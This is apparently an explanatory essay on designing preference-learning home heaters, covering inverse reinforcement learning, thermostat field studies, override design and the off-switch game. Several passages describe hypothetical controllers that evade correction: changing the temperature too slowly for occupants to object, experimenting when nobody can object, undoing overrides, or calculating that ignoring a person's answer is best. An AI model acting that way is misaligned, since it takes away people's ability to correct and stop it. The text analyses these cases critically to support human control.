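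Different beliefs can also produce the same behaviour. Bill thought a higher setting worked faster, but he also found it wasteful, even "sinful", so he sometimes chose the final temperature and waited, as a believer in the feedback theory would.

The heater may also be wrong to treat a high setting as a mistake, because the person may have a good reason for it. Kempton points out that someone who comes into a cold house still feels cold when the air reaches the right temperature, because their clothes and the walls are cold. Warmer air for a while would make them more comfortable. The valve theory also correctly predicts that turning the heating down at night saves fuel, whereas one woman's husband had used the feedback theory to argue that it saved nothing.

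### Modelling the mistakes

One response to Armstrong and Mindermann is to describe particular mistakes people make and estimate them together with people's preferences. They cite work by Evans and colleagues that does this for short-sighted planning and for giving too much weight to the near future.

Suppose an occupant sets the temperature to 23 °C when she gets into a cold bed, then wakes up too hot at 3 a.m. The Boltzmann model treats mistakes as random, so after thirty such nights it would give a probability near 1 that she likes sleeping at 23 °C. If the device instead assumed that people choose the night's temperature by how cold they feel at bedtime, it could infer that she wants a warm bed at 11 p.m. and a cool room at 3 a.m.

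The designers have to choose the right mistake to include in the model. If the occupant really does like a warm room and wakes because of a noisy relay, the more elaborate model will make her cold. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a wrong model of a person can lead to disastrous decisions made with high confidence. A heater can limit the damage by considering several explanations for her behaviour and changing its schedule only slightly while those explanations favour different settings.

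### Letting people teach the device

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person acts as if nobody were watching. In *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead describe a game in which a person and a robot both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. Because they share the reward, the person has a reason to teach the robot what it is, and the robot has a reason to learn.

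In their example, a person values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ, and can make two items in total. The robot watches and then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.52, the person acting alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, instead of one of each, worth 1.00. A robot that saw this and started with no idea of θ would infer only that θ was above 0.5, take the average of 0.75, and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to the person. If the person instead made one of each and the robot understood this as a sign of near indifference, it would make 50 of each, worth 50. That is a gain of 3.2 for the person, which outweighs the 0.04 lost by not making two paperclips.

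An occupant can teach a heater in a similar way. Someone who turned the dial up for a sick child could turn it back in the morning to show that the change was temporary, even if they would normally wait until evening.

But the person and the device have to agree on when the person is teaching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate the best result for a person and robot that can coordinate perfectly beforehand, which a guest who has never seen the heater can't do. If the heater treats the guest's choices as teaching, it may give too much weight to a setting chosen half asleep. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made larger versions of the game practical to solve and relaxed the assumption that the person acts rationally. Their version still assumes that the person knows exactly what they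 want, so it doesn't fit a couple who disagree about the bedroom temperature.

### Reading how a home is arranged

People also leave evidence of their preferences in how they arrange their homes. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) describes an example in which Alice tells a robot to go to a door but forgets to mention a fragile vase on the way. Because the vase is still intact even though Alice has been walking around the room, the robot can infer that she has been avoiding it.

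For each reward Alice might have had, their method adds up the probabilities of all the past sequences of actions that could have led to the room as the robot finds it. It gives more weight to rewards that make this arrangement likely, and combines the result with the instruction the robot received.

Shah and colleagues tested the method in small simulated worlds. The robot walked around the vase. It also found two apples in a basket beside some trees and started picking more without being told to. In another test, one of two batteries was gone and a toy train was still running. The robot put the remaining battery in the train, whereas a robot that tried to leave everything unchanged let the train stop unless its instructions mentioned the train. The method could not distinguish between Alice wanting the train to run and wanting to get rid of batteries, but here both led to the right action.

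The method failed when the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken. An intact vase shows that someone cares about it only if they could easily have broken it, so Alice's behaviour gave no evidence about this one, and the robot broke it. The sleeping occupant presents the same problem.

A robot mower with a camera could use this kind of evidence. A strip of long grass in the middle of a short lawn in June suggests that somebody has been mowing around it. But if the previous mower never reached the far corner, the long grass there doesn't show whether the owner wants it cut. The bedroom heater has no camera, so it can't detect that someone has moved a cot away from its grille.

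The method also needed an exact model of how the world works and a hand-written list of the features that might matter. In a follow-up, *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021), the software learned the features and how to simulate backwards from the present. It recovered fairly good behaviour for simulated robots from a few snapshots, but the paper concludes that such information can't completely replace other ways of specifying the reward.

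### Systems that learn from manual changes

Mozer and colleagues built a house near Boulder that learned from its inhabitants' manual adjustments. When somebody adjusted a light or the heating, the software treated the new level as the one they wanted in those circumstances. It used reinforcement learning to control the lights, mostly choosing the setting with the lowest expected cost and occasionally trying one at random.

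The lighting was hard to learn because there were 22 banks of lights with 16 levels each, and they responded slowly. A neural network therefore used movement, sound, the doors and the time of day to predict, four times a second, which parts of the house someone would enter in the next two seconds. The network could learn quickly because the sensors showed two seconds later whether each prediction was right. The software never received such a clear signal about whether the light was comfortable.

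The lighting objective counted discomfort only through its 1-cent charge for each manual adjustment, so in effect it treated anyone who left the lights alone as satisfied, including someone reading in poor light who didn't bother to get up. Suppose the software could dim a light by 20 W for five hours, saving 0.72 cents at the house's electricity price, and that anyone who objected would turn it back up at once. Dimming would lower the average cost if people objected less than 42% of the time.

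For heating, the cost of discomfort was zero when the house was empty and otherwise grew with the square of how far the temperature was outside a tolerated range. A full day at 5 °C outside that range cost the equivalent of either one or three hours' pay. The researchers compared the learned controller with simpler ones in a simulated house, using eight months of real data on when people were at home.

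| Heating policy | Daily cost if the discomfort is worth one hour's pay | Daily cost if it is worth three hours' pay |
|---|---|---|
| Learned controller | $6.77 | $7.05 |
| Constant 22.5 °C | $7.85 | $7.85 |
| 22.5 °C when occupied, 18 °C when empty | $7.49 | $8.66 |
| Set back between the usual departure and return times | $8.12 | $9.74 |

The learned controller was cheapest in both cases, but the simulation gave it an exact model of what the inhabitants found comfortable. The result is therefore evidence that software can predict when people will be at home, but not that it can infer what they like.

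*A reinforcement learning approach for thermostat setpoint preference learning* (Elehwany, Ouf and colleagues, 2023) describes a controller that learns occupants' preferences from unsolicited overrides, which are changes they make without being asked for their opinion. Many earlier learning controllers used a general formula for comfort or a fixed temperature range. The method is *off-policy*, so it can learn from settings the occupant chose as well as from its own.

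The researchers tested it on several kinds of occupant in a detailed building simulation. It learned the preferences of all of them quickly, with few experimental temperature changes. It saved substantial energy with most of them, although the amount depended on their preferences and how erratically they used the thermostat.

Researchers know the true preferences of simulated occupants, so they can check what the algorithm infers. But simulated occupants are an easier test than real people, who may turn the dial for reasons nobody thought to simulate. For example, an occupant might turn the dial to 24 °C to heat the room faster, and the algorithm, which imitates overrides, could learn to aim for 24 °C. Field studies are needed to find out how real households use their thermostats.

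Overrides may also come from different people. *Towards Personalization of User Preferences in Partially Observable Smart Home Environments* (Suman, Rivest and Etemad, 2021) uses Bayes' rule to estimate which occupant is present. Suppose one person's settings average 19 °C and another's 22 °C, both with a standard deviation of 1 °C, and each person is equally likely to be there. A setting of 21 °C then has an 82% probability of coming from the second person. In simulations with up to five occupants, the method identified them with high accuracy. It assumes that only one person is at home at a time, which is often false at night.

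### People who are still learning or mistaken

People may need time to find out what they want. Someone who has just moved into a flat might try 18 °C, then 22 °C, and settle on 20 °C after a few weeks. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning would treat the early settings as weak evidence that they like 18 and 22 °C.

Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, prove that an observer can learn which action is best for such a person by knowing only that the person's average loss from bad choices shrinks towards zero. In a simple setting such as the dial, the observer need only assume that the person's latest choice is the best one. But no method is guaranteed to learn how much better the best action is than the others.

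The heater's software might therefore find the occupant's favourite temperature without learning λ, the weight that determines how much warmth they would give up to save energy. Asking the occupant how much colder the room may get, as suggested earlier, would provide information that the dial may not.

An observer can measure the strength of a person's preference from how often they choose each option, under the stronger assumption that the person is Boltzmann-rational and their estimate of each option's value approaches the truth. If an occupant chooses 20 °C on 40 evenings and 21 °C on 20, the difference in value is ln(40/20)/β, where β is higher for people who more reliably choose the option they value more. The difference is 0.69 if β = 1 and 0.35 if β = 2. Unless the designers already know β, they can't tell whether the record comes from a careless person with a strong preference or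 a careful person with a weak one.

People may also be wrong about how the device works, so the software has to account for their beliefs as well as their preferences. In their survey of inference about both, Rawat and Rust describe people as choosing what they believe will bring the best results. They report that several rewards can explain the same behaviour, a problem that both economics and machine learning still face. When people's beliefs are also unknown, even more explanations are possible.

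The valve theory shows how a second observation can help. In the earlier example, an occupant who turned the dial to 24 °C had a 75% chance of wanting 20 °C. Suppose that 80% of these people turn it back once the room is warm, but only 10% of those who want 24 °C do. If the occupant turns it back, the probability that they wanted 20 °C rises to 96%. If they don't, it falls to 40%, although they may have fallen asleep. A heater that waited to see whether the occupant turned the dial back would make fewer mistakes than one that updated its schedule at the first turn. The timing of deliberate corrections matters for the same reason.

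### When the device changes the behaviour it learns from

All these methods become less reliable when the device influences the person it is observing. Mozer and colleagues listed "mutual adaptation" among the lessons from their house. An occupant who has learned that the heater warms the room at six may stop adjusting the dial because the schedule is good, or because adjusting the dial never seemed to help.

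Suman, Etemad and Rivest (2021) simulated this interaction in *Potential Impacts of Smart Homes on Human Behavior*. A simulated person could rest, exercise, spend time on leisure, or change the temperature or humidity, and the smart home lost a point for each change. When the person was similar to the average one used to train the home, the system worked as intended, and the average number of steps the person spent on adjustments fell from 21 to 11.

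Another simulated person had different temperature preferences and gained some relief from leaving an uncomfortable room. With the smart home, the number of steps this person used for adjustments rose from 26 to 36. They also began leaving activities unfinished, and their total reward fell from 264 to 197. Their constant switching between activities then made their preferences harder for the home to learn. The experiment shows that this cycle is possible, but not how often it happens in real homes.

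The home's objective was to avoid manual changes, which is risky for any device that can affect whether people bother to make them. A heater with a stiff dial, or one that quickly undid every change, would also record fewer overrides.

The heater could also lower the temperature too slowly for anyone to object. Under the override formula used above, an occupant who is awake turns the dial on 4.7% of nights when the room is at exactly the preferred temperature, and on 6.0% of nights when it is half a degree too cold. The software would need about seven years of nights at each temperature to clearly distinguish that difference from chance. By then the occupant might have started wearing a jumper to bed, and the heater could lower the temperature by another half degree with no more resistance than before.

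The occupant's preferences may really have changed by then. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) notes that psychologists expect people's preferences to depend partly on their surroundings and past behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning normally assumes a fixed reward, so the software would infer that the occupant had always liked 18 °C.

The manufacturer could check by returning the heater to its original 21 °C for a week, with the occupant's agreement. If the occupant leaves it there, their earlier silence was weak evidence that they preferred 18 °C. If they turn it down, they probably do prefer a cooler room now. But the heater helped create that preference, so a manufacturer that advertises low bills could not fairly claim the occupant had wanted a cooler room all along.

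## What field studies of smart thermostats found

Researchers who studied smart thermostats in homes found people changing the temperature because a visitor was hot, because the thermostat was new and fun to play with, or because heating had just become cheap.

### Living with the first Nest

For *Learning from a Learning Thermostat* (2013), Yang and Newman interviewed 23 people in 19 American households between February and September 2012. All the households had installed the first version of the Nest, which cost $249 when an ordinary programmable thermostat cost $30 to $40. In ten households, the main user also kept a diary for three weeks and sent in weekly screenshots of the thermostat's schedule.

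In February, a man in California said that his Nest seemed to understand what he found comfortable. By August he was thinking of removing it. "It makes assumptions, and I don't like the assumptions," he told the researchers. His pregnant daughter had come to stay and disliked the heat, so the family turned the temperature down for her. The thermostat then began repeating the change every day, though it had no information about when she would leave.

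Nine participants said that the Nest remembered their settings well enough, and eight said that the learning worked badly. Many of the satisfied participants kept regular hours or always chose similar temperatures, so a schedule entered once would probably have suited them nearly as well. People who adjusted the temperature as circumstances changed had more trouble.

The timing of the learning also caused problems. The Nest took about a week to build its first schedule, and one man spent that week constantly changing the temperature because it was fun. He found the resulting schedule "crazy", erased it, and started again, making no more than three changes a day. Later he deleted some temporary changes that the thermostat had stored, and it then seemed to stop learning. He never found out why and thought it was probably his own fault.

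One woman had found her previous thermostat so confusing that she wore a sweatshirt indoors, even in summer, instead of changing the temperature. A device that learned from overrides would have treated the lack of them as a sign that she was comfortable. She began adjusting the temperature once she had the Nest's phone app, although her preferences may have been the same all along.

The Nest also had an Auto-Away feature, which changed the temperature to save energy after about two hours without movement near the thermostat. A software developer working at home noticed that the house had warmed to about 80 °F (27 °C). He set it back to 73 °F (23 °C) and turned the feature off, but still walked past the thermostat once an hour for the next six hours in case it needed to detect him. A week later he found that the air conditioning had run all day in an empty house. He left Auto-Away off anyway,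 because he expected it to make the same mistake again. Four of the ten diary households wasted energy at some point because Auto-Away failed to start while they were out.

The sample was far from typical. Of the 19 main users, 18 were men, and most participants were affluent, technically skilled and keen on new technology. In 15 households the researchers interviewed only the main user, so they heard little from people who lived with a thermostat somebody else had chosen. If enthusiasts struggled to work out what the Nest was learning, a guest would probably do worse. The study cannot show how common these problems were.

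### Three designs and a changing price

*It is too Hot* (Alan, Shann and colleagues, 2016) compared three thermostat designs in 30 British homes over four weeks in February and March 2015. The price of heating changed every half hour, between 5p and 35p, following historical wholesale electricity prices. The researchers gave each household a £100 budget, deducted its heating costs, and let it keep the rest.

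Ten households used each design, on a tablet that controlled their central heating.

| Design | What happened when someone pressed "+" | What the software learned |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | The setpoint rose by half a degree | Nothing; people used four sliders to choose a temperature for each price level |
| Direct learning | The software updated its estimate of the person's preference and heated to that estimate | The preferred temperature at each price |
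| Indirect learning | The setpoint rose by half a degree for an hour, then the software returned to its own estimate | The preferred temperature at each price |

The direct design used Bayes' rule and treated each press as uncertain evidence, so raising the setpoint by half a degree could take several presses. All three designs had a "boost" button that turned the heating on for an hour. The software did not learn from boosts, because the designers meant them for exceptions.

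Most people who had an opinion about what the thermostat was learning said, correctly, that it was matching temperatures to prices. Some thought it was learning times of day instead, so that a change made at seven in the morning would be repeated at seven the next day. This mistake was more common with the indirect design. Two computer science PhD students made it, while an antiques dealer with the direct design described the learning accurately. Alan and colleagues suggest that people understand a learning algorithm better when they see its results directly. That is plausible, but the evidence is weak because each design had only ten households.

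Such a misunderstanding can make the software learn the wrong thing. Suppose someone turns the heating up at seven one morning to teach the thermostat when she gets up, and the price happens to be 30p. The software would infer that she is willing to pay 30p for heating, and would heat the house at that price even in the middle of the afternoon.

In the usage records, neither the number of setpoint changes nor spending differed by a statistically significant amount between designs. On average, households with the manual design changed the setpoint from the home page 37 times, compared with 13 for direct learning and 19 for indirect learning. The standard deviation in the manual group was 53 changes, so one or two households that changed it very often could have produced most of the gap. Average spending was £55 with the manual design, £55 with direct learning and £30 with indirect learning.

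Some people used the boost button for exceptions such as unusually cold mornings, as the designers had expected, but one woman said she liked to boost the heating when the price fell to 5p. That was a stable preference about price, which the software was supposed to learn, but she expressed it with the one button the software did not learn from. Other people put on a jumper or lit a wood-burning stove when the price was high, which the software could not detect.

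The learning algorithm used only the price and the chosen temperature. One participant sometimes came home to an overheated house and assumed that the thermostat had learned she liked it warm at that price. Her reaction was "Hell no. It's too hot!" Another wanted the house cooler at night, and participants also turned the heating on for showers and off while cooking. Because the algorithm had no data on the time or on what people were doing, it attributed all these changes to the price.

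Even so, everyone interviewed was happy for the thermostat to respond to prices on their behalf. Several valued being able to override it, and most felt in control. They had the system for only a month, though, and could keep the money they saved.

### A randomised trial of energy use

*The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies* (Brandon, Clapp and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024) used two randomised experiments to test whether smart thermostats save energy, which interviews cannot establish. The experiments followed 1,385 volunteer households in Northern and Central California for 18 months, from July 2012 to December 2013. Half of the households were offered a free smart thermostat with professional installation, and the others kept their existing thermostats.

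People in these experiments set the Honeywell thermostat's schedule themselves, could control it by phone, and saw how their settings compared with those of similar households. The thermostat learned how quickly the house warmed and cooled, so that it could time the change from one programmed temperature to the next, but it did not learn schedules. The results therefore concern smart thermostats in general and do not directly test learned schedules.

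Installers fitted the thermostat in 73% of the homes offered one. For these homes, the researchers estimated the following changes:

| | Predicted by engineering models | Measured | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | −1.3% | −0.09% | −4% to +4% |
| Gas | −4.0% | +1.70% | −2% to +6% |

Neither measured change differs significantly from zero. The ranges, calculated from the published standard errors, show that the gas result is strong evidence against the predicted saving. The electricity result is much weaker evidence, because a 1.3% saving falls well within its range. Brandon and colleagues write that their most detailed electricity estimate rejects the prediction, but the standard error they report for it is too large to support that claim.

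To explain the missing savings, Brandon and colleagues examined nearly four million events recorded by the thermostats in 372 of the homes between July 2012 and January 2013. Most people had programmed sensible schedules, with heating setpoints averaging 64 °F (18 °C). But they overrode the schedule nearly 1.7 times a day, usually in the direction that used more energy. The researchers conclude that these overrides helped cancel the savings the schedules would have produced.

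That explanation is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the missing savings. The researchers had no record of how people in the other group adjusted their old thermostats, and those people may have been just as active. The recording also covered only the first months after installation, when people may still have been trying out the new device. *Data-Driven Occupant-Thermostat Override Models for Winter Heating in Quebec* (Kaspar, Ouf and Eicker, 2024) reports about one override every two days. It also cites an analysis of 20,000 thermostats by Huchuk, O'Brien and Sanner, in which only a small proportion of the data showed behaviour that raised energy use by 2–4%.

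Brandon and colleagues also compared kinds of user in Northern California. Households that programmed more temperature changes than the median used about 8% less gas than the group without smart thermostats, which is close to what manufacturers advertise. The 10% of households that most often overrode the schedule used about 32% more than that group. The researchers warn that the behaviour may not have caused these differences, because they sorted households by what people did after installation. A family in a draughty house would probably turn the heating up often and burn a lot of gas with any thermostat.

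Overrides can also be misleading. A small number of households programmed about 55 °F (13 °C) in the morning, which in effect turned the heating off, and then overrode it at a different time each afternoon or evening. Brandon and colleagues think that these people left home at a regular hour but came back at varying times. They probably overrode the schedule because they had come home, not because they were dissatisfied with it. A learning thermostat that averaged the override times would often heat an empty house or leave someone in a cold one.

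The trial measured energy use but not comfort. If people had warmer evenings for about the same amount of gas, the thermostat may have done something they valued, even though it did not save energy.

### Why other studies found savings

Manufacturers have advertised much larger savings. In 2019, Nest claimed 10–12% on heating and 15% on cooling, and ecobee claimed up to 23% on both. Part of the difference is that these percentages apply only to the energy used for heating and cooling, which is almost 40% of what American homes use. A 10% saving on heating and cooling is therefore about 4% of a home's total energy use.

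Reported savings also depend on what the thermostat is compared with. Ecobee compared its thermostats with a home kept at a constant temperature. When it is 0 °C outside, the heater uses 24 kWh a day to keep the bedroom at 20 °C. Letting the room fall to 16 °C between eleven at night and seven in the morning saves about 1.4 kWh, or 6%. A manufacturer could claim that 6% for a thermostat that lowers the temperature automatically, but an occupant who already turned the dial down every night would save nothing.

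Self-selection can inflate the figures further. Nest based its claim on a study that compared early buyers in an energy-monitoring programme with people in the programme who had not bought the thermostat. Someone who spends $249 on a thermostat to save energy may also be about to take other steps, such as insulating the loft. Brandon and colleagues single out two groups of earlier studies as clearer and better designed. These found savings of roughly 1–6%, which is not far from their own result, given its uncertainty.

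The heating equipment may explain some of the remaining difference. *A Look Inside the Eye on the Wall* (Kelsven and Weber, 2016) reports on 176 homes in Washington State where a utility installed Nest thermostats to control heat pumps. Savings were significant on average but varied widely between homes. In the eight homes with usable metering data from cold weather, the heat pumps ran 26% of the time before the Nest was installed and 13% afterwards, at similar outdoor temperatures.

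Lower room temperatures could explain only part of this, since run times fell even in homes that became warmer. The average heating cycle had lengthened from 14 to 30 minutes. Heat pumps use a lot of energy starting up, so Kelsven and Weber suggest that fewer, longer cycles made them more efficient. The utility had also configured every thermostat to use the inefficient backup heater as little as possible. Neither change requires knowing what the occupants like, and neither would help the bedroom heater, which turns all its electricity into heat however long it runs.

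The metering evidence is weak because most homes had only two to four weeks of data from before the installation, and some residents worked for the utility or had friends who did. Kelsven and Weber therefore estimated savings from the utility's billing data instead.

None of these energy studies compared the same thermostat with schedule learning on and off, so they don't show how much energy the learning itself saves. Alan and colleagues came closest with their manual and learning designs, but their groups were too small to reveal a difference of a few per cent.

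### What an override is evidence of

*Heating in human-HVAC interaction for smart homes* (Korus-Du, Stevens and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 541 studies from engineering, psychology, sociology and other fields, and found that each field tends to explain overrides differently. Comfort researchers attribute them to discomfort, and interface researchers to people correcting the device's mistakes. Researchers who study households point to disagreements over who controls the temperature, and those who study energy poverty point to people trying to limit their bills. More than one explanation can apply to the same override.

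If an occupant turns the bedroom heater down from 20 to 17 °C at nine in the evening, the right response depends on why they did it.

| Reason | Evidence that would support it | What the heater should learn |
|---|---|---|
| Discomfort: the room is too warm for her | She makes the same change on other evenings when the room is at 20 °C | A lower evening setpoint |
| Repair: the heater warmed the room for a bedtime that has changed | The change comes just after the heater starts by itself | A later start, with the same temperature |
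| Disagreement: her partner likes it warmer | Someone turned the dial up an hour earlier | Nothing about either person until it can tell them apart |
| Saving money: she would like 20 °C but can't afford it | The electricity price has just risen | A smaller weight on comfort, with the same preferred temperature |

A thermostat that always treated the temperature people keep as the one they like would do most harm to those who keep a room cold because of the price of heating. It would record 17 °C as the preference of a person who is cold at 17 °C, and would keep the room there after the price fell. Korus-Du and colleagues make a similar point about energy use, which can be low because a home is efficient or because its occupants are going without heat.

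The review concludes that a log of events can establish what changed and when, but not why. Finding the reason also takes records of the room's temperature, an account of what the device's actions were meant to achieve, and the occupants' explanations. The review does not estimate how common each reason is. It covers only work in English, and almost half of the studies were found by following up references, so it may favour frequently cited ideas.

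Kaspar and colleagues give a rough idea of how rarely temperature alone explains an override. They wanted to model overrides caused by discomfort, using winter data from 701 Quebec homes whose owners had volunteered their thermostat records. They kept only the homes where people were more likely to turn the heating up when the room was colder, with a fairly weak correlation of 0.2 as the threshold. Of the 701 homes, 119 (17%) met it.

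People in the other 582 homes may still have been cold at times. Overrides are rare, and a rare event usually has a low correlation with anything, even its cause. Kaspar and colleagues also list habit, saving energy and inefficient use of the thermostat as possible reasons for the weak correlations. Even among the 119 homes, people in one group turned the heating up when the room averaged 21.0 °C, while people in the other waited until it averaged 19.2 °C.

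The field studies suggest that an override is good evidence that someone wants the device to do something different now, but much weaker evidence of what they will want tomorrow. In the California homes, people programmed an average of 26 temperature changes a week and made about 12 overrides, so a thermostat that copied every override into its schedule would have had to revise nearly half of it each week. Because most overrides used more energy, the schedule would also have drifted towards higher energy use unless people were equally careful to turn the heating back down.

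Waiting for an override to recur only partly solves the problem, as the flu example showed. A daughter who stays for a week can produce seven matching overrides, so the thermostat would also need to drop the change quickly once people started reversing it.

It is still unclear how much weight to give an override, because none of these studies asked people at the time of each change why they made it. A manufacturer could collect that evidence by asking a sample of willing users, soon after an override, whether they wanted the change for tonight or for every night. Until someone does, designers who write a learning rule that treats most overrides as lasting preferences are guessing.

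## Letting people correct or stop the device

Someone who turns the bedroom heater down at two in the morning has noticed a mistake that the controller missed. They need the change to take effect that night, even though it may be weak evidence of what they will want the next day. Designers have to decide how long the change lasts, whether the heater learns from it, who is allowed to make it, and whether it works without a network or an app.

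### Designing the override

The table gives one reasonable set of answers for the bedroom heater.

| What the occupant does | How long it lasts | Does the schedule learn from it? | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns the dial up | Until the next scheduled change, or four hours at most | Only after a repeat, and with the occupant's agreement | Anyone in the room |
| Turns the dial down | Until the next morning | Only after a repeat, and with the occupant's agreement | Anyone in the room, or an app user |
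| Presses "pause" | Until someone presses it again; frost heating stays on | No | Anyone in the room, or an app user |
| Turns off the mains switch | Until someone turns it on again; nothing runs | No | Anyone in the room |

A temperature increase should expire sooner than a decrease because people forget about it, and holding the room at 24 °C instead of 20 °C for a week uses about 34 kWh more. An "off" command should not expire. The occupant may have smelt burning and gone out, and a timer that restarted the heater three hours later could start a fire.

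The heater needs both a pause button and a mains switch because "off" can mean two things. A person who is too warm wants the heating to stop but still wants the pipes protected from freezing. A person who smells burning wants no current in the heater, so the mains switch has to cut off the frost thermostat too. If the heater had only the mains switch, people would use it to turn the heater off on warm October evenings, and some would forget to turn the heater back on before the first frost.

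The schedule should not learn from either kind of "off". Otherwise, if someone switches the heater off at eight one evening because of a burning smell, it could learn to leave the room cold at that time. For ordinary changes, the heater can offer the choice "Tonight, or every night?", but overrides were so frequent in the Californian trial that offering it after every change would soon annoy people, so it is better to do so only when a change has recurred.

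Anyone in the room can use the dial, including a guest or a child, because it cannot override any of the limits. If a toddler turns it to maximum, the room gets too warm for a few hours, but the guard still keeps the air below 26 °C. App users can turn the heating down from anywhere but cannot turn it up, because that would let a landlord or a former partner reverse a change the person in the bedroom had just made.

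The dial and both switches should control the heater directly, without going through a server. An app is a convenient extra for someone already in bed, as long as the heater works without it.

### The off-switch game

An override is useless if the controller works around it. A controller that restores its own setpoint ten minutes after every change leaves the occupant with almost as little control as a disconnected dial would. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a machine that maximises expected value would do best to leave people in control.

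In the game, a robot is considering one action. It can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either allows the action or switches the robot off. The robot's goal is to benefit the human, but it is uncertain whether this action would.

Suppose the heater is considering warming the bedroom at five in the morning. If the occupant is getting up early, which has a probability of 0.6, the warmth is worth +2 to her. Otherwise the heat will wake her too soon, which is worth −4. The heater's options have these expected values:

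- Acting at once gives 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 4 = −0.4.
- Doing nothing gives 0.
- Deferring to an occupant who always knows what she wants gives 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.2, because she stops the action exactly when it would harm her.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a rational human is never worse for the robot than acting immediately or switching itself off. Deferring is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action might be either good or bad. They compare this to a theorem in decision theory that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision, since being switched off gives the robot information about what the human wants.

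The result depends on the robot treating use of the switch as a human choice. Unplugging the bedroom heater registers in its software as a power cut, and a controller that models every interruption as random gains nothing by waiting for one. If it expects a random half of its proposals to fail, the expected value of waiting is half of −0.4, or −0.2, which is worse than doing nothing.

### Occupants who make mistakes

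If the occupant gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, she sometimes stops heating she would have liked and sometimes allows heating that wakes her. The value of deferring becomes

0.6 × 2 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 4 × *e* = 1.2 − 2.8*e*

This reaches zero when *e* is about 43%. Above that error rate, the heater does better to leave the heating off without asking. Leaving it off by mistake is usually harmless, since the occupant can still turn it on.

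People probably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Under the noisy-choice model used earlier, with β = 1, the occupant would wrongly refuse useful heating 12% of the time and wrongly allow harmful heating less than 2% of the time. Deferring would still be worth about 1.03. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the game to any robot belief and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

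A controller has less reason to defer when it is more confident about what the occupant wants. In the table, the payoffs stay at +2 and −4, and only the probability that the occupant wants the heating changes.

| Probability that she wants it | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring if she never errs | Error rate above which deferring is no longer best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.4 | 1.2 | 43% |
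| 90% | 1.4 | 1.8 | 18% |
| 99% | 1.94 | 1.98 | 2% |
| 100% | 2 | 2 | 0% |

In the last three rows, the heater's best alternative to deferring is to act against the occupant's answer. Acting against a person's answer is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

But the calculation uses the controller's own estimate of how likely it is to be right. The heater that learned 23 °C from two nights when someone had flu could assign a 99% probability to its schedule being right and still be wrong. On these figures, the calculation would favour ignoring anyone who was wrong more than one time in fifty. The mains switch should therefore cut the power whatever the controller calculates. The game is more useful for choices that have to be left to software, such as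 when to ask before acting and how long to keep a user's change.

### When the occupant knows less than the device

The original game assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption and find that the robot sometimes does better by not asking the human, even when the human is perfectly rational.

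In their example, an assistant is about to run code that deletes some files. The user knows whether the computer has the old or the new version of its operating system, and the assistant can identify which version the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely. Running code that matches the system has a payoff of 3 on the old system and 5 on the new one. New code crashes the old system, for a payoff of −5, while old code fails on the new system, for a payoff of −1.

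If the assistant always asks, the user's best policy is to refuse on the old system and agree on the new one, which gives an average payoff of 1. The pair can average 1.75 if the assistant asks only about new code and simply runs old code, which can do little damage.

The assistant can always defer to a user who knows everything it knows. When the user knows less than that, Garber and colleagues found cases where giving the user more information, or the assistant less, meant that the assistant's best strategy was to defer less often. Letting the two exchange a limited amount of information could have the same effect, though it never lowered their expected payoff. Their model covers a single decision by a rational user and assumes that asking the user has no downside.

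This supports dividing authority over the heater by subject. The occupant knows better than any sensor whether she is too warm, so the controller can defer to her about comfort. But she cannot tell that the inside of the casing has reached 118 °C, so she should not be able to hold off the thermal cut-off.

### When nobody is there to object

Most household devices act without proposing anything first, and people object afterwards if they notice. An occupant who is awake may still prevent most of the harm. If she always stops unwanted heating after a fraction *f* of the harm has occurred, starting without asking is worth 1.2 − 1.6*f*. That is 0.4 if she stops it when half the harm is done, and positive if she stops it before three quarters is done.

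An occupant who is asleep or out cannot stop the heater, so the designers have to choose what it does when no one answers. Suppose the heater asks first, and a perfectly informed occupant is there to reply with probability *q*. If it goes ahead when it gets no reply, the expected value is 1.2*q* − 0.4(1 − *q*), or 1.6*q* − 0.4, which is negative if she is there less than a quarter of the time. If it does nothing instead, the expected value is 1.2*q*, which is never negative.

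A device should treat silence as permission only when the action would be worth taking unsupervised. For example, if frost heating at 5 °C is worth +2 with probability 0.95 and −4 with probability 0.05, the expected value of heating without an answer is 1.7. A heater that waited for permission in an empty house would let the pipes freeze.

The basic game also leaves out the burden of being asked. If a beep at five in the morning lowers the occupant's payoff by 1.5 because she loses sleep, deferring is worth −0.3 even if she always answers correctly. The heater should then do nothing, or ask the evening before. Garber and colleagues cite work by Freedman and Gleave showing that the main results of the off-switch game hold only if giving feedback places no burden on the human.

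Someone may also be in the room but unable to object. A baby or a person with advanced dementia can set off the motion sensor without being able to use the dial, so an untouched dial does not show approval, even when the sensor detects movement. A controller that treated it as approval could learn to experiment at three in the morning, when it is unlikely to be corrected.

### Learning from a push

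If a device moves, a person can correct it by pushing it, which conveys more than turning a dial. Robots have traditionally treated a push as a disturbance and returned to their original path when the person let go. *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, 2017) instead treats the push as evidence that the robot has the wrong objective.

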